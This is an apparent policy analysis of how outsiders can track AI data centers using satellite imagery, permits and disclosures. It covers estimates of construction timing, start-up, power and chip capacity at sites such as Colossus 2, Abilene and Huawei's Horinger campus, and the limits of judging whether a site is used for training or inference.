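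In the Gulf states, outsiders depend heavily on what developers announce. The Federation of American Scientists lists Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and China as less transparent countries, where it thinks satellite images are particularly useful to policymakers. But after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, American satellite companies, under pressure from the Trump administration, stopped supplying pictures of the Middle East to journalists and researchers, according to Hindustan Times' *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran’s war effort*. Chinese companies supplied their own pictures instead.

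China gains the most from this asymmetry, because its analysts can use American permits and Epoch AI's list and check both with China's own satellites. China had more than 640 remote-sensing satellites in orbit by the end of 2025, second only to the United States. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best Chinese commercial images are as sharp as those from Vantor, a leading American supplier. *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Changguang Satellite, which is under American sanctions, published pictures of both headquarters in June 2026 and called them "routine satellite news".

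American intelligence agencies have their own satellites, so the paperwork matters less to them than to outside researchers. They still can't easily learn what a Chinese developer plans to build next, because a satellite can't photograph a hall before construction starts. Officials may therefore overestimate China's plans, as happened with the Soviet missile forces that Grabo mentions. In that case Chinese secrecy would hurt China too, because Beijing couldn't easily prove that it was behind.

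### Checking announcements against images

Developers announce their schedules to attract investors, customers and political support. Satellite images often show that they are running late.

The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates is the most closely documented case. In May 2024, the future site held only two fenced construction yards with some vehicles and temporary storage units, and an analyst could not have told from the image what would be built there. On October 15, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a center with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists found this accurate because the ground was already disturbed the day before. A sharper image in November showed the beginning of a road. Khazna said the center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months.

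On April 21, 2025, Khazna claimed that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows large stretches of bare ground where the eastern part of the building would stand, and images from May 28 and June 10 show concrete still being laid over the dark base layer. By August 22, metal supports were visible across much of the building, but the eastern end still had none. The roof was well advanced by November 13. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists allows. But the same April announcement had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, more than a year after the company's original date for starting operations. The new date was in line with the 18 to 30 months that most data centers take from concept to commissioning.

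A rival that relied on the first announcement would have put Ajman's start-up well over a year too early. That error hardly matters for a 100 MW site, but the same error about a gigawatt site could lead a government to think it had run out of time to respond.

Permits can also understate what has been built. At SpaceXAI's first Memphis site, an aerial survey found 35 gas turbines against 15 permitted, so an analyst who trusted the permits would have missed more than half of them. The company received permission for 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, and a satellite image from that October shows 12. The survey used an airplane, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images would have been good enough to count the turbines. A foreign government could therefore have made the same discovery without entering American airspace.

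Images also reveal construction pauses that owners have little reason to announce. Epoch AI found that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, and concluded that the phase would take longer than planned. An analyst would have been wrong to read the pause as a sign of restraint, because Microsoft had not given up on the site. Epoch AI now expects it to be the only site above 2 GW in 2028.

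The broadest evidence on delays comes from SynMax, a company that uses satellite images to track construction for paying clients. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* summarizes a 2026 Financial Times report that used SynMax's data. According to the report, about 40 percent of the American projects due that year were at risk of delay. Large projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others looked likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months, though the companies denied it.

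LongPort's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* reports that the developer Vantage had said it would deliver the first building of one campus in the second half of 2026, but in early April only one of the six planned buildings showed any sign of construction. SynMax thought the first building would be ready in December at the earliest, and not until the end of 2027 if work went at the usual pace. The paper also reports that in Milam County, Texas, where OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had described a 1.2 GW campus taking shape, images showed that work had begun on only one facility. OpenAI replied that construction was "proceeding as planned and will accelerate from here."

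SynMax has a commercial interest in finding delays. One of its posts, *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), is aimed at investors who might buy its data. SynMax's 40 percent figure is also a forecast made in the spring, and builders in a hurry can catch up. But a second data company reached a similar conclusion. Sightline Climate estimated in February 2026 that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. Typical projects take 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that capacity could not have opened on time.

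SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that among projects on cleared land totaling 136 GW, developers had canceled only one, a 150 MW solar plant. SynMax concludes that cleared land is a highly reliable sign that a project will be finished. If so, land clearing would be a better milestone than its low cost to the owner suggests. But the sample includes power plants as well as data centers, and many of the projects are unfinished and could still be canceled. The figure is better evidence that developers rarely give up soon after clearing land than that they nearly always finish.

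### From farmland to a running campus in Ulanqab

The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, owned by the Chinese wind-turbine maker Envision, shows how little time a watching state may have before a site starts up. Satellite images from July 2025 show farmland and a small village there, according to an investigation by Al Jazeera's open-source unit, as reported by the news site Lebanon24. About 15 months later, in late October 2026, Envision handed over a first phase of about 200 MW to its customers. The main building has 120,000 square meters of floor space.

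Other accounts put the handover earlier and the capacity lower. Envision (2026) announced that the campus was in operation on August 6. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* gives the first phase as 120 MW, already allocated to two Chinese technology companies. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), who toured the site for SemiAnalysis in September, also give 120 MW in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* and report that Envision delivered the phase within a year. The higher capacity figure might count total facility power and the lower one only IT power, but that would require an overhead ratio of about 1.7, far above the usual range. The building may have been ready in August and taken over by the customers in October, though none of the sources confirms this.

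Sources disagree even more about the final size. Envision advertises more than 2 GW, while Tan and colleagues expect 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027. The satellite images establish only when work started. Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus* lists construction as scheduled from April 2025, but images from three months later still show fields. A foreign analyst who had found the project description could have known where to look before construction was visible.

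Colossus 2 went from land clearing to computing even faster, but SpaceXAI started with an existing building. Envision built on open ground, in a zone where nearly 30,000 construction workers were working on 22 data center projects, according to a local report that Tan and colleagues cite. An analyst who checked the site in July 2025 and again a year later would have seen first a village, then a building weeks from opening.

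Chinese builders may also work in a different order. At the VNET campus in the same city, Epoch AI found that one building had all its chillers in place but no roof yet. Epoch AI expected it to be running by the end of 2026, based on earlier buildings on the campus. Its usual assumption of 150 days from finished roof to operation would have put the date in the spring of 2027. Rules of thumb from American sites can therefore make a Chinese start-up look months further away than it is.

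Fast construction doesn't guarantee computing power, though. American export restrictions still limit China's supply of advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, so a finished hall in Ulanqab could stand idle until chips arrive.

### Telling a finished building from a running one

From above, an empty data center looks much like a full one: construction has stopped, the cooling units are in place and there are a few cars in the parking lot. Analysts therefore often have to rely on indirect clues. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI judged the first chips at Colossus 2 to be running partly because the gas turbines looked connected and had little construction around them, and partly because of Elon Musk's posts.

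Heat is more direct evidence that a data center is running. A thermal camera can pick out the machinery that removes heat from the chips. If that machinery is no warmer than its surroundings, the computers are probably off. Sunlight also warms roofs, so pictures taken at night are easier to interpret.

SynMax gives an example from Vineland, New Jersey, where the cloud company Nebius plans six 50 MW units. Industry records listed the first as operational since October 2025 and the second since February 2026. On March 9, 2026, SynMax flew a thermal drone over the site. The first building looked finished, but its rooftop cooling units were uniformly cold. The second was still a steel frame, with crews putting up wall panels. SynMax concluded that neither was running.

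The evidence that the second building was not running is hard to dispute, because it was still a frame without walls. The evidence on the first building comes from a single flight, and SynMax, which was using the post to sell its drone service, had already suspected that the site was late. A building with only a few racks switched on might have looked almost as cold. Still, a unit running anywhere near 50 MW should have had visibly warm cooling machines, so the October start date was at best very misleading.

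A government watching a rival would need the same evidence from orbit. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), by the British company SatVu, claims that the company's satellite images can show when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and that its service works continuously and in any weather. These claims deserve some skepticism. SatVu published them in January 2026, about eleven weeks before it launched its HotSat-2 satellite. Thermal cameras also can't see through thick cloud, and a single satellite passes over a given site only now and then.

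SatVu claims that its example, a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, shows which transformers and cooling units are working, which is the kind of detail an analyst would want. The image supports the claim that a thermal satellite can show activity, but an analyst couldn't use it to tell what the computers are doing, because the heat from a bitcoin mine looks the same as the heat from an AI data center.

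Ordinary optical images sometimes also show that a building is running. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan blade appears in a different place in each color and leaves a colored smear. Epoch AI concluded that a building at Huawei's Horinger site was running in August 2026 because the structure was finished and its cooling tower fans showed these smears. The method requires very sharp images, and a still fan doesn't show that a building is idle, since operators switch off cooling they don't need.

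With any of these methods, analysts can only tell that a site started up between the last image that shows it idle and the first that shows it running. High-resolution images of a given site are sporadic, so that gap can be weeks or months long unless someone pays for more. A government that planned to act when a site first started running would want to begin buying extra images as soon as it saw the cooling units arrive.

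## Estimating power and computing capacity from outside

Once a government has found a rival's data center and confirmed that it is running, it will want to know how much computing the site can do. Nobody can count the chips from outside, so analysts use the outdoor cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site can supply to its computers, then estimate how many chips that power could run. Satellite images provide most of the evidence for the power estimate but very little for the chip estimate.

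### Counting the cooling machines

A data center's cooling capacity limits how much computing equipment it can run for long. Epoch AI gathered manufacturers' published specifications for hundreds of cooling machines and built statistical models that predict a machine's cooling capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. An analyst can get all of these inputs from a sharp enough satellite image.

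Two formulas then convert the machines into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling machines also remove heat from power supplies and lights, so a site needs somewhat more cooling capacity than IT power. Dividing the cooling capacity by the cooling overhead gives the IT power, and multiplying that by the peak PUE gives the power the whole site needs at full load.

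Companies usually publish their average PUE over a year or so, and Epoch AI expects the peak to be slightly higher because cooling systems use the most power on hot summer days. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more. Epoch AI's default ratio is lower for the biggest cloud companies to reflect this gap. Sites that cool with air instead of evaporating water tend to need a higher ratio. An error in the PUE affects only the total facility power, which is one more reason to define a threshold in IT power.

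A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a good test of the cooling model. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document for the site gives the capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute equal one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

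144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The model and the permit differ by about half a percent.

This agreement confirms how much heat the towers can remove, but not how much power the computers use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each of the three running buildings at 79 MW of IT power, a little over a third of the 210.5 MW cooling capacity. Power supplies and lights can't account for the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or planned for hotter chips later, the seven towers may serve more than one building, or Epoch AI may have relied on other evidence for the IT power. An analyst who had only the image and divided the cooling capacity by an ordinary overhead would have estimated more than twice the listed IT power. Cooling capacity is therefore safer to use as an upper limit on what a building can run than as a measure of the computers installed there.

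### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it had a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and its model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI started with larger errors and tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch AI's broader finding that 80 percent of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value is a safer guide to a new site.

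Manufacturers' specifications allow for much larger errors. A machine's real capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions such as fan speed and the temperature of the water and air. The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts can count cooling towers but can't determine how fast the fans turn. Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors of a factor of two in practice. It also reports that 80 percent of errors are within a factor of 1.4. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that would mean fewer than one estimate in a hundred is wrong by a factor of two or more, which fits with what Epoch has seen.

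If the errors in these estimates are symmetric, there is a one in ten chance that the true value is less than the estimate divided by 1.4. A government would then need an estimate of 1.4 GW to be 90 percent confident that a site has passed one gigawatt of IT power. The largest site so far, Colossus 2, is estimated at 1.246 GW, so a government would need other evidence, such as SpaceX's filing, to be that confident it has passed a gigawatt.

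Growth in a site's capacity is easier to measure than the capacity itself. If the owner doubles the number of chillers and the new ones are the same model, cooling capacity has doubled, even if the analyst is wrong about what one chiller can do. A state tracking how fast a rival is expanding will get steadier numbers by following the same sites over time than by comparing sites with different designs.

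### Misreading the machines

The error is a few tens of percent only if the analyst has identified the cooling machines correctly, because cooling towers remove far more heat per unit than machines that only blow air. A cooling tower in Omaha handles about 30 MW, while the 121 chillers at Colossus 2 in September 2025 were enough for about 200 MW, or less than 2 MW each.

Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW. It recognized the error because a building of that size couldn't plausibly use so much power, and it later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. A government watching for a gigawatt at one site might have concluded from the first estimate that a single building had passed that threshold. The error was easy to catch only because the estimate was so extreme. With a fifth as many machines, the model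 would have given 300 MW, which would have looked reasonable.

Amazon's standard data centers have no visible cooling fans to count. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, so analysts have to use other evidence, such as generator permits or chip numbers. This gap matters because Amazon operates New Carlisle, one of only two sites above a gigawatt. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

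Cooling designs are also changing in China. At Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, which removes the need for central chiller plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. The heat still has to leave the building, but an analyst who expected chillers and saw none might think the building was unfinished.

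SpaceXAI's first Memphis site, Colossus, uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an estimate has to combine two models. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and considers this in line with the published capacity of 300 MW. But the range is so wide that a government with a threshold of 400 MW couldn't have told from the cooling alone whether the site had crossed it. The local utility's figures, which add up to 300 MW, were far more precise.

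### Settling on a number for Abilene

Images of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene show substations and gas turbines as well as rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. The developer, Crusoe, also reported information on power and chip numbers in its 2024 impact report. Epoch AI collected six estimates of each building's total facility power, some from direct reports and some from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

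Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building is a judgment about which sources to believe, not an average. It is below the middle of the range, about 165 MW, so Epoch AI must have given the lower estimates more weight. For the campus's eight buildings, 147 MW each comes to 1,176 MW of total facility power, while 190 MW each would come to 1,520 MW.

Other figures fit the lower number. Dividing 1,176 MW of total power by Abilene's 824 MW of IT power gives a peak PUE of about 1.43, which is reasonable for a site with air-cooled chillers. Tom's Hardware, summarizing a SemiAnalysis report, also puts Abilene's IT capacity at about 820 MW. This is some support, because SemiAnalysis has its own model of data centers. But both estimates may rely on the same company statements, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

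A state estimating the capacity of a rival's secret site would seldom have six sources. It might see only the cooling machines and a substation, which would put it closer to the situation at Colossus than at Abilene.

### From megawatts to chips

The next formula turns IT power into a number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum heat output the manufacturer lists for one chip. The server overhead accounts for the other parts of an AI server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for all chips, based on expert advice and an Nvidia reference design. For servers that aren't Nvidia's, Epoch AI uses a combined figure of 1.74 for the two overheads.

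Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and uses chips rated at 1 kilowatt. Overhead raises the power needed per chip to 1.74 kilowatts, so the site can run about 57,500 chips. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, which is about right for Nvidia's B200, the site has the computing capacity of about 144,000 H100s.

The formula requires knowing which chips a site uses, which owners often don't disclose. Epoch AI infers the chips from its estimates of which companies own which chips, and assumes that chips start running about one quarter after their sale. For example, it would assume that a Google site starting up in early 2026 used a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 used Nvidia's B200.

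The start-up date therefore helps determine the estimate of computing capacity. The buildings at Omaha show how much difference this can make, because Epoch AI gives every one of them the same 79 MW:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | Estimated computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
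| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

An analyst who tracked only megawatts would see five equal increases in power, though the last building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first. The owner could also replace the chips in Building 1 with newer ones, raising its capacity several times over, perhaps without any change visible in satellite images.

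Chip type matters even more when comparing countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* describes a hypothetical 400 MW data center with 312 MW left for AI processors after cooling, networking and ordinary servers. That could power 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, or 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, which hold 384 Ascend 910C chips each. The Huawei site would have more chips, about 200,000 against 155,000. But a 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100, so the Huawei site would have about 152,000 H100e and the Nvidia site about 388,000.

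When the owner does disclose the number of chips, analysts can run the calculation in the other direction and check the cooling estimate:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but it seldom has the data for it. Even a disclosed number can be ambiguous. The technology news site TechSpot quotes Elon Musk as saying that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs were operational at Colossus 2. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so he could have meant 110,000 GPUs or 220,000. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean the number of GPUs.

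Power capacity can help show whether the first cluster at Colossus 2 had 110,000 or 220,000 GPUs. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 145 kilowatts per rack, so 110,000 GPUs would need about 220 MW and 220,000 would need about 440 MW. Colossus 2 had enough chillers to cool about 200 MW when the cluster was about to start, so 110,000 GPUs is much more likely.

The last conversion, from chips to H100e, uses each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheets normally list a speed that applies only when the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI halves that figure because most large training runs can't use the shortcut. Failing to halve it for one country's chips would double that country's apparent capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure but cautions against relying on operations per second alone. Chips also need fast memory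 and fast connections between them, so two sites with equal H100e may not be equally useful for training.

| Step | What the analyst assumes | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling machines to heat removed | The machines are the type they appear to be and run under ordinary conditions | A misidentified type, unusual fan speeds, machines hidden indoors |
| Heat removed to IT power | The owner installed little more cooling than the computers need | Spare machines, or cooling for chips that will arrive later |
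| IT power to number of chips | The racks are full, and the chips match what the owner was buying at the time | Empty racks, smuggled chips, a wrong start-up date |
| Number of chips to H100e | Peak speed on 8-bit numbers reflects useful capacity | Slow memory or networking, work that uses another number format |

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia is harder to assess than Omaha or Abilene because the owner discloses much less. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from commercial satellite images and public sources in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI.

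Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which the company designs mainly for training and running large models. The campus has three zones, called West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings in each, but the cooling equipment on the roofs differs. In the South zone, cooling towers and chillers crowd the roofs. In the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor has no visible cooling equipment. None of the cooling equipment had changed for at least six months, so Huawei was probably not still installing it.

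The North buildings have little cooling, and AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left them out of their estimate. A few racks of AI chips might be running there, but the cooling couldn't support many, so any error should be small.

That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South, and the cooling model gave them a combined 286 MW of IT power. Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that each was running. At three of them, colored smears showed that the cooling tower fans were turning. One of these also had what looked like water vapor above its towers in a later image. Epoch AI's page for the site gives the sequence:

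| Building | Zone | Evidence | Start of operation | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | Moving fans, later vapor | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | South | Moving fans, parked cars | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | South | Moving fans | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | West | Official filing of completion, no sign of operation | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |

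Epoch AI's dating was cautious. Building 4, for example, already had its cooling towers in March 2026, but a crane still stood over it and no vapor was visible, so Epoch AI didn't count it as running until May, when an image showed moving fans and cars parked in front.

The four buildings in the table add up to 216 MW rather than 286 MW because Epoch AI allows for racks that may be empty. It multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the rack occupancy that local reports give for the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. The three running buildings total 170 MW on this basis.

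Cottier and Bye had no list of the chips inside, so they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time, assumed four months between sale and operation, and matched the result to each building's start date. This gave a mix of Ascend 910C and older 910B chips in Building 1 and only 910C chips in the others. They estimated that about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B were running, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

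Two checks suggest that the central figure is plausible. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger would have taken about 11 percent of them. That is a large share for one campus, but Horinger is among Huawei's largest. The estimate also implies about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, close to what ChinaTalk's figures for Huawei's systems imply.

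Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the research, mentions two more checks, the substation's capacity of 304 MW and the backup generators' 230 MW. The substation has to supply the cooling as well as the computers. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 286 MW of IT power would need about 343 MW in total, which exceeds the substation's capacity, while 216 MW would need about 260 MW, which fits. The lower figure is more plausible if the substation serves only these four buildings.

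Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. This implies about 1.1 million H100e for Colossus 2, roughly its size in June 2026. Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100e in the more recent count, so Horinger's share is about 5.5 percent. Even the top of Horinger's confidence interval would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger's rank within China is much less certain. Of the sites they examined in depth, Cottier and Bye think only the VNET campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's site at Wuhu are likely to match or slightly exceed it. But the interval for Horinger alone is so wide that the three could easily rank in a different order.

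Epoch AI expects a sixth building to start up in early 2028. According to one report, it can hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 accelerator cards, so Epoch AI could base its estimate on the number of chips instead of the cooling. At 76 percent occupancy, the building would add 135 MW but only about 37,000 H100e. That is about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 480 in the buildings running now. Applying the present ratio to the new building would overstate its computing capacity by about three-quarters.

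### Which step adds the most uncertainty

The top of the interval for Horinger is nearly four times the bottom. A rough calculation shows how much of this comes from the power estimate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error on a logarithmic scale. If 80 percent of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4, and 90 percent of the possible values for Horinger's computing capacity lie between 36,000 and 141,000 H100e, then

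σ(power) = ln 1.4 / 1.28 ≈ 0.26

σ(total) = ln(141/36) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.41

If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the power estimate accounts for about 40 percent of the total variance. The later steps, mainly estimating the type of chip and the share of racks in use, account for about 60 percent. This assumes that power at Horinger is as easy to estimate as at an average site. It may be harder, because many American sites have permits to check against, and then the power estimate would account for more of the variance.

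The occupancy rate is a weak assumption because it describes a whole development zone, not just Huawei's buildings. If every rack in the three running buildings were full, they would have about 107,000 H100e, and if half were full, about 53,000. Data on empty capacity in China are generally poor. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, and dispute the common belief that much of it stands empty. They sell their own model of the Chinese market, which gives them a reason to find fault with other estimates, but a spread that wide is hard to dismiss.

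Getting the type of chip wrong can cause the largest error. If the running buildings at Horinger held smuggled Nvidia chips like those at Colossus 2, the same 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, far above the top of the interval. This is unlikely on a campus where Huawei has strong reasons to use its own chips. The risk is greater with other Chinese owners, who would buy Nvidia chips if they could get them. The mix of chips also led to Epoch AI's revision for Wuhu, which nearly halved the site's estimated computing capacity but barely changed the power estimate.

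The chip estimate usually adds the most uncertainty when the owner keeps its hardware secret. When the owner discloses its chips, as SpaceX did for Colossus 2, most of the uncertainty disappears, and analysts can use the cooling machines as a check.

### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their view, the number and type of chips and the power consumption are difficult to determine from images. The Federation replies that images can't show the hardware indoors but are valuable for independently verifying construction and making broad estimates of capacity.

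Analysts can now estimate how much power a site can supply, usually within a factor of 1.4, but they still can't measure how much it consumes. Epoch AI's range for consumption, 60 to 80 percent of capacity, is a general figure for AI data centers, and an image of Horinger can't show whether a particular month was above or below it. Moving fans and water vapor show that a building is running but reveal little about how hard it is running.

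Heim and Pilz are still right about the type of chip, which analysts have had to get from sources other than images. Epoch AI assumed the type at Omaha from the owner and the date, Cottier and Bye inferred it at Horinger from sales, and at Colossus 2 it came from the company. Estimates of the number of chips have the same weakness, because analysts calculate them from the power and the assumed type. Analysts can estimate the power in megawatts from images, but the type and number of chips depend on records that a government could restrict or falsify.

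Their objection therefore holds for images alone but is much weaker when images are combined with sales data. With both, officials in Beijing and Washington can be confident that Horinger has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing capacity, because that gap is much larger than the errors in the estimates. They can't be confident that one site is 30 percent larger than another, or that a site has just crossed a threshold in H100e. And if Huawei had a secret supply of better chips that drew the same power, the pictures of Horinger would look the same.

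## Judging what a data center is for

A government could know a rival's computing capacity exactly and still not know what the rival uses it for. AI developers use the same kinds of chips to run experiments that test ideas, to carry out the final training run that produces each model, and to run the finished model for customers or their own staff, which is called inference. Owners can also rent their chips to other companies, which may do any of the three. A big training run and a building full of chips doing inference look the same from orbit, though a government that fears a rival's next model would worry much more about the training run.

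### A site that changed jobs

SpaceXAI's first Memphis site, Colossus, has been used both to train models and to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that the company trained Grok 4, its 2025 model, there. In May 2026 Anthropic rented the entire site, with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic would get the capacity within a month and use it to serve paying subscribers to Claude, its AI model. The chips, chillers and substations stayed in place, so an analyst comparing satellite pictures from April and June would have seen no sign that a different company was now doing different work there.

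SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting Anthropic part of the capacity of both sites for $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX share-sale filing quoted by Willison (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. After the initial periods end in early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI could then take back hundreds of megawatts for training in three months, far faster than anyone could build them.

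A developer can shift its own computing even faster. In its filing, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that computing. It trains Claude on the same Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips it uses to answer customers' requests. Moving chips between these jobs is mostly a matter of scheduling software, so it could happen between satellite passes.

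### Clues from outside

Power density is good evidence that a building contains AI chips, and Cottier and Bye used it to exclude the thinly cooled North zone at Horinger. But training a model and running it to answer questions (inference) use the same hot, tightly packed racks, so density can't distinguish them. Supplier documents can't distinguish them either, since Huawei designs the servers at Horinger for both. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of users.

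Outsiders could learn more from the mix of chips if they could see it. During training, every chip has to finish its share of a step before any chip can start the next, so fast chips wait for slow ones. Inference doesn't need this coordination. Colossus 1 has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s, according to an analysis by the South Korean bank Mirae Asset Securities, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. SpaceXAI reportedly got only 11 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google.

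A site with mixed chips may be a poor place for a record run, but its owner can still train on the uniform part. Epoch AI says Grok 4 was trained at this site and puts the run at 246 million H100-hours, which the 150,000 H100s could have supplied on their own in about 68 days. If Epoch AI is right about the location, Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that the mixture made the site unusable for training Grok.

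A site beside a big city is modest evidence that a data center is for inference, because a company might build near its customers to answer them quickly, while a training run can happen anywhere with cheap power. A remote site is hardly evidence of training, because distance adds little delay to inference. Light covers about 200 km of optical fiber per millisecond, so a round trip to a data center 1,500 km away takes about 15 milliseconds, while a model often needs several seconds to write its answer. DeepSeek reportedly plans to answer users' requests from Inner Mongolia. Anthropic plans more inference capacity in Asia and Europe, but mainly because banks, hospitals and governments need their data to stay in the region.

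Fast links between buildings would be better evidence of training. A company can serve customers from separate halls that barely communicate, but a single training run across several halls needs them to exchange enormous amounts of data at every step. But the fiber runs underground, and a trench between two halls might carry power or water instead. Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one data center whether or not they are networked. Developers can also spread training over several sites, so the absence of a link wouldn't rule it out.

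In countries that publish permits, it is easy to learn who owns a data center, but the owner may not be the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but give only part of them to the groups that build their most advanced models. That split is so uncertain to outsiders that Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Because rental deals are often secret, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a building even after a thorough analysis.

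Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10 to 15 percent. An AI data center picked at random was therefore probably not used for frontier work. Frontier work is more likely at the biggest sites, since Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene all serve leading developers.

A data center's power use could in principle reveal more about its purpose than any satellite image. Chips in a training run tend to compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power draw can swing up and down within seconds. Inference varies with user demand, which is higher in the daytime. A grid operator with fast meters might be able to tell these patterns apart. Average power use doesn't distinguish training, because Epoch AI assumes that training draws about three-quarters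 of peak power, which is within the 60 to 80 percent typical of AI data centers. Owners can also smooth the swings with batteries or generate their own power, and a foreign government would need to obtain the utility's records.

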